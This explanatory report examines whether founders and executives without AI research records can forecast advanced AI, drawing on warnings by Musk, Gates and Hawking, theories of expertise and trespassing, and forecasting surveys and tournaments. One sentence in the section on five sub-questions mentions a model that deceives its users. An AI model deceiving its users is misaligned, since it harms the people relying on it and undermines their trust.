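# Whether business leaders without AI research records can credibly forecast advanced AI and its risks

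## The dispute over who may speak about AI's future

Some of the best-known predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who have never published research on it. Founders, chief executives and investors tell interviewers, shareholders and governments when machines will match human ability and whether that will be safe. For more than a decade, some AI researchers have replied that these people do not know enough to judge. Nobody can directly check a claim about a technology that does not exist yet, so listeners tend to ask who is making the claim.

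Here, a *business leader* is a founder, chief executive or investor with no AI research record. A *research record* is a body of documented technical work in AI, published or not, that other researchers have used or judged.

### The warnings and the objection, 2014 to 2017

In August 2014, Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). That October he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably our "biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. At the same event he compared AI to "summoning the demon", and thePhrase made the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Musk spoke more casually than the headline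 suggests, since he was answering a question from the audience (Live Science, 2014, *Elon Musk*) and offered the threat as a guess.

Two more warnings followed within months. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the software he used to communicate, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took questions on Reddit. He said that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent (far more capable than people at nearly everything), and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*. All three men were replying to questions. None gave a probability,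 and only Gates gave even a rough date.

Journalists then went to researchers for a second opinion. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the writer questioned Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up in which Musk had invested. The writer said they were chosen for their research experience, not their known opinions. They all saw superintelligence as remote and therefore a low priority. The writer generalized from this about whose views deserve attention, and asked why "random, unsupported comments from anyone", including Gates, should persuade the public otherwise.

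Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, contrasted the same three men with five people who were less alarmed. Three of the five worked on machine intelligence: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Michael Littman of Brown University, and Jeff Hawkins, who had co-founded the handheld-computer maker Palm before starting a machine-intelligence company. The other two were an economist and a professor of applied ethics. People who warned about AI seem to have faced stronger demands for AI credentials than those who offered reassurance.

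The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known version of the objection in July 2017, two days after Musk had called for governments to regulate AI before it was too late. Brooks was the founding director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and had co-founded two robot makers. He said that people who call AI an existential threat "share a common thread, in that: they don't work in AI themselves", and gave Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as examples (AIwire, 2017). Executives from Toyota's research institute and Amazon's robotics division sided with him before the same MIT audience, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. The Amazon executive, Tye Brady, said that "we will always be in charge of our technology".

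In an interview reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), Brooks also attributed the outsiders' mistake to people misreading a machine's performance as competence. When a person does a hard task well, an observer can safely assume a good deal of related ability, but a machine may do one task superbly and fail at a closely related one. Those who build AI products learn this when their systems don't work.

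Later versions of the objection dropped two of Brooks's points. The first was that practical experience mattered. He said people in the field knew "how hard it is to get anything to actually work through product level", which a person can learn without publishing a paper. The second was that researchers could also be wrong. In an October 2017 essay, which Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes, he wrote that new AI and robotics take far longer to spread than people "in the field and outside the field imagine". Atkinson (2018), by contrast, argued only from credentials, saying that Musk was an engineer, not a computer scientist, and that the computer scientists who build and study AI held a completely different view.

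Business leaders also disagreed with one another. A week after Brooks spoke, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Neither man had an AI research record. Metz reports that Zuckerberg had tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears at a dinner in November 2014 with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers. Demis Hassabis, the researcher who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told Metz that he found both men's views extreme.

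### Scott Alexander's list

As early as May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a detailed answer to the claim that real AI researchers did not share the worry about AI. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander, 2015) described how the standard dismissal had changed. At first, critics said that only internet cranks were concerned. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, critics said that a few academics and businesspeople might be concerned, but no real expert was. Alexander complained that the press kept quoting the same few sceptics, and he set out to name researchers on the other side.

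Alexander included only well-respected industry scientists and full professors with many highly cited papers. Each also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from AI or about a near-term "singularity", when machine intelligence outruns human ability to follow or control it. Ten living researchers qualified, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward; and Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Alexander added two dead pioneers of computing, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

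The list refutes the statement that no serious researcher was worried, but it cannot show how many were, because Alexander picked people for holding the view. On that question he cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which researchers on average put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He conceded that people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond. He also thought the two camps were closer than the headlines suggested. Both agreed that human-level AI was not near and that a few bright people should start on the problem anyway. They differed mainly over how soon preparation had to begin.

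Alexander accepted his opponents' standard and listed only eminent researchers. His list showed that some people in the field shared the views of Musk, Gates and Hawking, but it left open whether those three men's opinions added anything to what the researchers already thought. There is reason to doubt that Musk's did. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), when Musk met Hassabis in 2012, he explained that he wanted to reach Mars in case war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Their warnings may therefore not be independent evidence of the danger.

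### What has changed since

Brooks's distinction between those who warn about AI and those who work in it fits Musk less well than it once did. Musk helped to create the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015 and founded a second AI company, xAI, in 2023. CoinGape's *Elon Musk Predicts SpaceX AI Could Reach Fable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Level* notes that SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. He still has no AI research record, but he has some experience of turning AI into products.

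Researchers and executives have also signed the same warnings. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hassabis, Legg and Russell, along with Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Bengio, whose answers Popular Science had contrasted with Gates's fears eight years earlier, also signed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

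These statements show that insiders worry too. They give much less support to any particular prediction by a business leader, since neither contains a date or a probability. The signers also disagree about what they want. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but who signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. Altman did not sign in 2026, though he said that the industry might have to slow itself down. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that he also said "we are now, like, in the singularity", but a researcher's signature on a general warning does not support a claim like that.

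Brooks has continued the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt Roomba maker iRobot says Elon Musk's*, reports that Brooks regards Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants as "pure fantasy thinking".

### Who the speakers are

The phrase "tech leaders" covers people with very different connections to AI research. The table sorts the most quoted of them by their past work and their current role in the industry. *Researcher-executives*, who run AI companies and also have AI research records, serve as a comparison.

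| Group | Person | Place in the AI industry | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies without a research record | Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which owns xAI; co-founded OpenAI | Online payments, rockets, electric cars |
| | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Start-up founder, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator |
| Suppliers and investors | Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips | Electrical engineer and chip designer |
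| | Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies | Co-wrote the early web browser Mosaic; co-founded Netscape |
| Outside executives and public figures | Bill Gates | Runs no AI company; co-founded Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI | Programmer and software executive |
| | Stephen Hawking | None | Theoretical physicist |
| Researcher-executives | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Doctorate in neuroscience; published AI research |
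| | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Doctorate in physics; published AI research |

The organisers of the 2023 statement made the same distinction. They labelled Hassabis and Amodei "AI Scientists" and Altman and Gates "Other Notable Figures".

Several of these people have serious technical training, so "non-technical" would be the wrong word for them. Huang designed chips and Andreessen wrote software that millions of people used, but they lack work in AI that other researchers have used or judged. Hawking was not a business leader, but he belongs in the table because the objection applied equally to him, which shows that it was not about business as such. Zuckerberg fits in the first group because the company he runs, now called Meta, builds its own AI models.

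### Two arguments about credentials

Spelled out, the case against listening to business leaders has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Credible forecasts of advanced AI require an AI research record.
2. These business leaders lack such a record and have nothing that can stand in for it.
3. Therefore their forecasts deserve no weight.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. The first premise could mean that forecasting AI requires knowledge that only doing research provides, or it could mean only that a research record is a convenient sign that someone has the knowledge forecasting requires. On the weaker reading, other signs might serve as well, so the second premise has to rule out substitutes such as years of close discussion with researchers, access to unreleased systems, and a history of correct predictions. The first premise is also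 an empirical claim, and it would be doubtful if people with research records forecast AI no better than people without them.

The conclusion that these forecasts deserve no weight is severe, and a person could reject it while still giving them very little. Giving a forecast no weight means leaving one's beliefs unchanged after hearing it, not judging it false. The conclusion applies equally to Musk's alarm and Zuckerberg's optimism.

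People who defer to business leaders rely on a rival argument, usually without stating it. The argument is that people who built great technology companies must have seen where technology was going, that this foresight carries over to AI, and that their forecasts of AI therefore deserve special weight. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* said of Musk's 2014 warning that when a technological pioneer worries about AI, "the world listens". Even the Popular Science writer conceded, with some irony, that Gates, Hawking and Musk might know something others did not "by virtue of being incredibly smart guys".

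Business success is doubtful evidence that a founder can forecast AI. Many founders bet on a view of the future, and the public mostly hears from those whose bets paid off, so success may reflect luck, timing or management skill as much as foresight. Seeing a market for electric cars may also have little to do with judging how fast machine learning will improve. When Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled in 2017, they had reached opposite conclusions about the danger of AI. Both had built enormously successful companies, so their success can't show which of them was right.

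### What a forecast says, and how to score it

A *timeline claim* is about when a given AI capability will exist. A *risk claim* is about how likely or how severe harm from AI will be, and it may warn or reassure. People often confuse the two. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell, one of the most prominent people warning of the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers directly about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

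Timeline claims can't be marked right or wrong until it is clear what is supposed to arrive. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026), explaining a forecast that Musk made at Davos in January 2026, uses a stricter definition, under which machines must equal the human brain in every meaningful domain, including emotional understanding. Musk's own wording also changes. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares his April 2024 guess that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 with his August 2026 claim that AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treats the second as the first with a later date, which is roughly fair, though the second leaves out physical work and requires superhuman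 performance across everything else.

Forecasting researchers use two standard measures. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all of a person's forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For N forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o,

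Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

and lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Imagine that two people forecast whether each of five AI capabilities will exist by the end of next year, and only one does. The first person gave all five a 90% chance. The success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four failures adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 3.25 / 5 = 0.65, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The second person gave all five a 20% chance. The success adds 0.64 and each failure adds 0.04, for an average of 0.80 / 5 = 0.16. This person is perfectly calibrated, since one in five of the events happened, but gave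 no indication of which one it would be. A third person who gave 80% to the capability that arrived and 10% to each of the others would score 0.016. Forecasters therefore score better by knowing which events will happen as well as by being honest about their uncertainty. Five forecasts, let alone one, are far too few to separate skill from luck.

*Superforecasters* are generalists whom researchers selected for high measured accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. They matter here because their standing rests on scores rather than credentials in any field. Business leaders almost never make forecasts that can be scored this way. A scorer cannot convert "probably" or "my guess is" into an exact probability, and a risk claim like "biggest existential threat" has no date by which it can be judged.

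Some of what business leaders say about the future of AI is a target or a sales pitch rather than a forecast. A forecast states what the speaker expects to happen. A target states what the speaker's company is trying to do, and a manager may deliberately set it too high to make people work faster. A sales pitch is meant to win customers or investors. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) contains all three from Musk within a few months. In June 2026 he set a target for SpaceX to release a new AI model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, which the company missed. In September he pitched its latest model as a strong "everyday workhorse".

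Musk said that same month that he was "cautiously optimistic" of matching the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI within two to three months. This statement is harder to classify. It is worded as a forecast, but it concerns his own company's product, and he made it as head of a listed company whose shareholders were reading. If SpaceX misses the date, that will be some evidence of how Musk sets deadlines for his engineers, but little evidence of how well he judges where AI as a whole is going. His claim about "anything digital" by the end of 2027 is a better test of that judgement, because it depends on the whole field and not only on work he directs.

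## What counts as expertise about AI's future

The case against business leaders rests partly on the premise that they have neither a research record nor a substitute for one. Whether anything can substitute for a research record depends on what expertise is, and the main definitions in philosophy and sociology do not mention publications.

### Knowing the answers and knowing the evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defined an expert by knowledge rather than reputation. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because most people may know little about the domain, the expert must also know a substantial amount about it. The expert also needs the skill to use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly.

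Forecasting AI means answering new questions, so skill at answering them matters more than how many facts a person already knows. Someone may know exactly how today's language models work and still have no reliable way to infer from that what models will do in ten years.

Goldman also separated a field's primary questions from its secondary ones. When AGI will arrive is a primary question, while what evidence bears on it and what prominent researchers make of that evidence are secondary. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. In Goldman's weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and the debate thoroughly but may be wrong about the answer. Nobody can yet show strong expertise about the date of AGI, because nobody knows the right answer. A listener can check for weak expertise by asking a business leader for the best evidence against his own forecast and seeing whether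 researchers recognise the reply. Novices can't count an expert's true beliefs, so Goldman listed five kinds of indirect evidence they can use instead.

Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter that shares Goldman's main title, argued that having many true beliefs does not make someone an expert. He imagines Max, who can't do any advanced mathematics but whose close friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, instantly answers whatever he asks. Max ends up with far more true mathematical beliefs than most people and can answer new questions correctly by asking Andrew, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore prefers to define experts as people who have more of the relevant evidence than most people, reason from it better, and are competent as a result.

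A chief executive with a large research staff is in something like Max's position. If Max repeats exactly what Andrew told him, a listener has nearly as much reason to believe Max as to believe Andrew. But if Max adds a claim of his own, neither he nor his audience can tell whether it follows from what Andrew said. Similarly, an executive who reports that the company's researchers expect some capability in five to fifteen years is passing on expert opinion. Shortening that to "in about five years" adds a guess, but both statements sound equally well informed to outsiders.

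Grundmann also requires experts to reach a minimum level of competence, however little everyone else knows. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his day, although schoolchildren now know better. Franz Gall claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull, but he was never an expert at it, because nobody can do it competently. If the evidence available now can't support a forecast of AI twenty years ahead, nobody is an expert at making one, with or without a research record.

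### Learning a field by talking

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. People with *contributory expertise* can do a field's work and add to it. People with *interactional expertise*, who fall between the researcher and Max, can follow and discuss that work competently but can't do it themselves.

Collins based the idea partly on himself. In the mid-1990s he began a long study of physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the end of the decade he was joining in their technical conversations. He could neither perform the experiments nor work through the mathematics, according to an American Scientist review of the pair's 2007 book. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether the team had learned enough about noise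 from a 40-metre prototype to build 4-kilometre detectors. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of the exchange. Collins held his own in the technical talk, but he had taken his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, so his fluency let him follow and press an argument without giving him an independent one.

Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who has only ever talked with practitioners could, in principle, become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They accept that they may be wrong. They looked for limits to the claim with imitation games, in which a judge questions people and tries to tell who belongs to a group. To their surprise, the games with blind participants did not reveal any. They also hold that understanding gained this way can equal a practitioner's for making technical judgements, which would make interactional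 expertise a serious substitute for a research record.

Interactional expertise is hard to get, however, and reading papers isn't enough. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the 2007 book, places knowledge from a field's literature a step lower, because a reader may not know which work the field considers important. Collins and Evans think people's fluency decays unless they keep talking to those who do the work. They also warn against an "interactional expertise lite", which people claim without anyone having established that they have it. In the companion paper, *Expertise revisited II*, they add that interactional expertise rarely matters when citizens want to intervene in technical decisions.

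Running an AI company therefore gives a business leader the chance to become an interactional expert, but the job title doesn't show that he has become one. Years of conversation with AI researchers can at most bring his understanding up to theirs, so if theirs isn't enough to forecast AI, his won't be either.

### Trespassing and its defences

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines people who skip this apprenticeship. *Epistemic trespassers* are competent in one field but pass judgement in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for diseases. When medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud.

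Subtler cases involve what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which require evidence or skills from at least two fields to answer. His argument about them has four steps.

1. To answer a hybridized question reliably or responsibly, a person needs enough evidence and skill from each field involved.
2. The trespasser has these for one field and recognises that he lacks them for another.
3. He therefore has reason to think that he formed his answer badly.
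4. So he has reason to be less confident in it, unless he has reason to accept some defence, meaning a fact showing that he broke no rule of good judgement.

The argument is about how the trespasser reached his belief, which may still be true. Ballantyne does not say how far confidence should fall. He objects to people holding confident opinions on another field's questions, not to their investigating them. He wrote mainly about scholars, so applying the argument to founders means treating building companies as their home field. That seems fair, since it is the competence their admirers cite.

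Ballantyne thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of the three defences he considers. One is that the other field contains nothing relevant. This defence works for astrology, but people often dismiss research they don't do themselves too readily, and showing that a field is worthless usually means learning a good deal of it. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, but then the trespasser would have to explain why informed people still disagree.

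Ballantyne expects trespassers to appeal most often to the remaining defence, that their skills carry over. Admirers of successful founders make the same assumption. Psychologists have found that skills carry over best between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted their aim better than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. In a 1980 experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure. Ballantyne concludes that a trespasser needs a track record in the new field before he can trust that his skills have transferred. A classical pianist who claims to be able to play bebop without having studied jazz should demonstrate it by playing. Even if a trespasser's skills do transfer, he still lacks the new field's evidence.

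On this account, a founder's skills should help more with some questions about AI than with others. Founders regularly judge whether customers will pay for a product, but few have had to judge whether a new training method will fix a particular weakness in language models.

Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing on other fields, and suggests never doing it alone. A trespasser's answer becomes more reasonable if a colleague from the other field tests it and finds it sound. The heads of AI companies employ many such colleagues. But Ballantyne concedes that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a colleague represents the field, which is a serious problem for a chief executive. His researchers chose to join his company, perhaps because they shared its view of the future, and he can promote or dismiss them. Agreement from a rival laboratory or an academic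 critic would be better evidence.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers (people who judge questions outside their own field) have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a justified trespasser must also know how to defer, and to whom. Deferring, in their sense, allows cautious dissent but requires taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously. They say this know-how comes from long experience in a domain, and that trespassers almost always lack it. A business leader who has spent a decade among AI researchers is more likely than most trespassers to have it, and would show it by knowing which researchers disagree with them and why, and by expressing less certainty on those points.

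In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith rejected the idea that fields have rightful owners. He argues that experts mostly certify one another, which works well in a field like chemistry, where they can make things happen that cranks can't. But members of a group can also agree to treat one another as the authorities on a subject when they lack the expertise they claim, which he calls squatting. He accuses string theorists of promising for years that their theory was testable, and one school of macroeconomists of defending models that bore little resemblance to reality and led to bad advice in the financial crisis.

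AI researchers pass Smith's chemistry test for building AI, because their systems work. But that doesn't show they can predict how good later systems will be in twenty years, let alone what companies and governments will do with them. When reporters in 2015 treated machine-learning researchers as the natural authorities on AI's long-run danger, they assumed that people who can build AI can also forecast its future.

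Smith's case for including outsiders is weaker. He chose successful ones, such as Zeynep Tufekci, a journalist who argued for masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic while health authorities advised otherwise, and he admits that the pandemic also produced plenty of cranks. He also cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters each thought of more novel solutions to the other groups' problems with safety gear than to their own. That finding is about novelty, which is useful for invention but doesn't make a forecast accurate.

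### Five questions inside one forecast

A prediction that AI will transform the world by some date combines answers to at least five smaller questions, which call for different knowledge.

| Question | What a forecaster needs to know | Who is likely to know more |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability: what will AI systems be able to do? | How current methods work, where they fail, and what recent experiments found | AI researchers |
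| Computing power and money: how much will companies be able to build and spend? | Chip production, electricity supply, construction, and investors' willingness to pay | Chip makers, investors and heads of AI companies |
| Adoption: how quickly will firms change their work to use AI? | What customers buy, how organisations change, and who is liable for mistakes | Executives who sell to such firms or run them, and scholars who study how technologies spread |
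| Harm: what could go wrong, and how badly? | How systems fail, what malicious users could do, and how well defences work | AI safety researchers, together with specialists in the area at risk, such as biology or computer security |
| Government response: what will states require, forbid or pay for? | Law, politics and relations between countries | Officials and political scientists, with some help from executives who negotiate with governments |

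Business leaders may know more than researchers about computing power, money and adoption. This matters even for forecasts of technical capability alone, since what researchers can build depends partly on how many chips their employers can buy. A researcher who forecasts capability in 2030 has to assume something about investment, and an investor may be better informed about that. Forecasting investment also requires assumptions about capability, because investors will keep paying only if they expect the systems to improve and customers to want them.

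Expertise on one question doesn't necessarily extend to related ones. Levy observes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that someone who can assess claims about the evolution of viruses typically can't judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Similarly, an AI researcher who knows why a model deceives its users typically can't judge whether a legislature should ban the model.

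How much each question matters is disputed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three researchers who study AI's effects on society, argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They would like institutions to shorten such delays.

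They complain that many AI chief executives overlook these bottlenecks, for instance when predicting a century's worth of progress within a few years. The essay they link to for that prediction is by Dario Amodei, who is a researcher as well as an executive, so if this is a mistake, researchers can evidently make it too.

Whether it is a mistake depends on whether sufficiently capable AI could get round the bottlenecks by itself. If it could, technical capability would determine the rest, and researchers' knowledge would count for most. If it couldn't, the date of AGI would be a poor guide to when people's lives would change, and a hospital manager might be worth hearing alongside a machine-learning professor. Kapoor and colleagues present their position as one of the founding theses of a new research organisation, and have yet to test much of it. Two of them had argued in 2025, in AI Snake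 Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, that methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales, and that large economic effects would take decades. Neither essay lends credibility to the typical business leader who predicts AGI, because the executives who know most about adoption run ordinary firms, while those who make the famous predictions mostly run or fund AI companies.

### What experience can teach

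Everyone in the table's last column has some kind of experience, but experience doesn't always produce good judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when it does. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied skilled intuition in firefighters and others. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

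Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Experienced fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse because there are probably early signs of it and they have seen many fires. Stock pickers don't develop a comparable sense, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, the prices would already reflect it. They put long-term political forecasts in the same class as stock picking, citing research in which experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

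AI researchers satisfy both conditions in their daily work. They run an experiment, see the result within days or weeks, and adjust, so a good researcher's hunch that a training run will fail deserves respect. They cannot practice predicting the arrival of AGI this way. AGI has not arrived before under any agreed definition, so there are no earlier cases to learn the signs from, and someone who predicts it twenty years ahead will wait up to twenty years for feedback.

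Executives learn quickly whether a product sells or a new manager works out, but they get no more practice than researchers at predicting when AGI will arrive. They may also mistake luck for skill, as people who succeed by chance in an unpredictable environment are prone to do. Kahneman and Klein note that many of the gut decisions celebrated in business books owe more to luck than to genius. A founder who was right about one improbable technology may sincerely believe that he has a gift for such predictions.

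Professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others that look closely related, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors are good with hard figures like accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals have trouble telling where their skill ends, and confidence is an unreliable sign of skill. An AI researcher who is often right about the results of next month's experiments can feel equally sure about a forecast for the next decade.

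The two conditions apply only to intuition. Where regularities are weak, a simple statistical rule can outperform expert judgement because it applies the same cues consistently. A forecast that projects a measured trend and states its assumptions may therefore have some value even if the forecaster's instinct does not. Claims about what models will do in six months can also be checked soon and often, so a person who tracked the results could learn from them. Technical capability may also turn out to be more regular than politics, but Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about political forecasts applies directly to forecasts of how governments will respond to AI.

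### Huang, Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the clearest example of a business leader who has something to stand in for a research record, at least on one of the five questions. His years of designing chips give him contributory expertise in a field that AI research depends on. He may well be an expert, in Goldman's strong sense, on how much computing power the industry can produce over the next few years, and an AI researcher who guessed at that figure would be the one trespassing. But Huang is at best an interactional expert on how much more a model can do with ten times as many chips, because that is a question about machine learning.

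Sam Altman runs a company full of AI researchers, so he has had about as good an opportunity to learn how they think as anyone who isn't one. It is hard to tell from his interviews whether he has learned it, because few interviewers could catch a subtle technical mistake. A fair test would be several hours of questioning by researchers who don't work for him. Until that happens, his statements about what future models will do are best treated as reports of what OpenAI's staff believe, mixed with his own additions, which nobody outside the company can identify. This caution doesn't apply to what he says about raising money for AI.

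Elon Musk's expertise is harder to judge. Through OpenAI and xAI he has had years of contact with researchers, but he has also been running car and rocket companies. If Collins and Evans are right that fluency fades without regular conversation, his may be patchy. His engineering experience is relevant to how fast a company can build data centres or robots. It is relevant to his claim that AI will do "anything digital" by the end of 2027 only to the extent that computing power is the obstacle.

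Demis Hassabis, who is both a researcher and an executive, meets every definition of expertise here for current AI technology. He has contributed to the field and can weigh its evidence himself instead of relying on someone else's judgment. His research doesn't give him comparable authority on how quickly hospitals will adopt AI or what governments will do about it. On those questions, he has roughly the same experience as any other chief executive of a large AI company. He can explain and defend the technical part of his AGI forecast better than Altman could, but neither man has had the repeated practice and feedback that would make his intuition about the year trustworthy.

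## Whether research expertise improves forecasts of AI

If forecasting advanced AI requires a research record, people who have one should predict AI better than people who don't. For years nobody could test this, because surveys mostly covered AI researchers, who mostly gave dates decades away. Since 2022, forecasting researchers have asked AI specialists, economists and generalists the same questions, and some of the deadlines are soon enough that the answers can be scored.

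### Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of it arriving by about 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys happened in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

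The question's wording made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the combined answer was 2116, almost seventy years after the date for every task. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The researchers' knowledge of machine learning did not give them a stable view of when machines would overtake people.

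In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues cautioned that subject experts have often forecast badly and that, as far as they knew, their respondents had no unusual forecasting skill. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that such surveys paid people the same regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. They also note that the researchers who answered the 2016 survey tended to have less experience and fewer citations, and that researchers like these expected high-level machine intelligence sooner.

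### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A better test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and the others specialized in the risks under discussion, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The participants finished in October, a month before ChatGPT came out, and by mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions.

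Four of those 38 were about how well AI systems would do on hard tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
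| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

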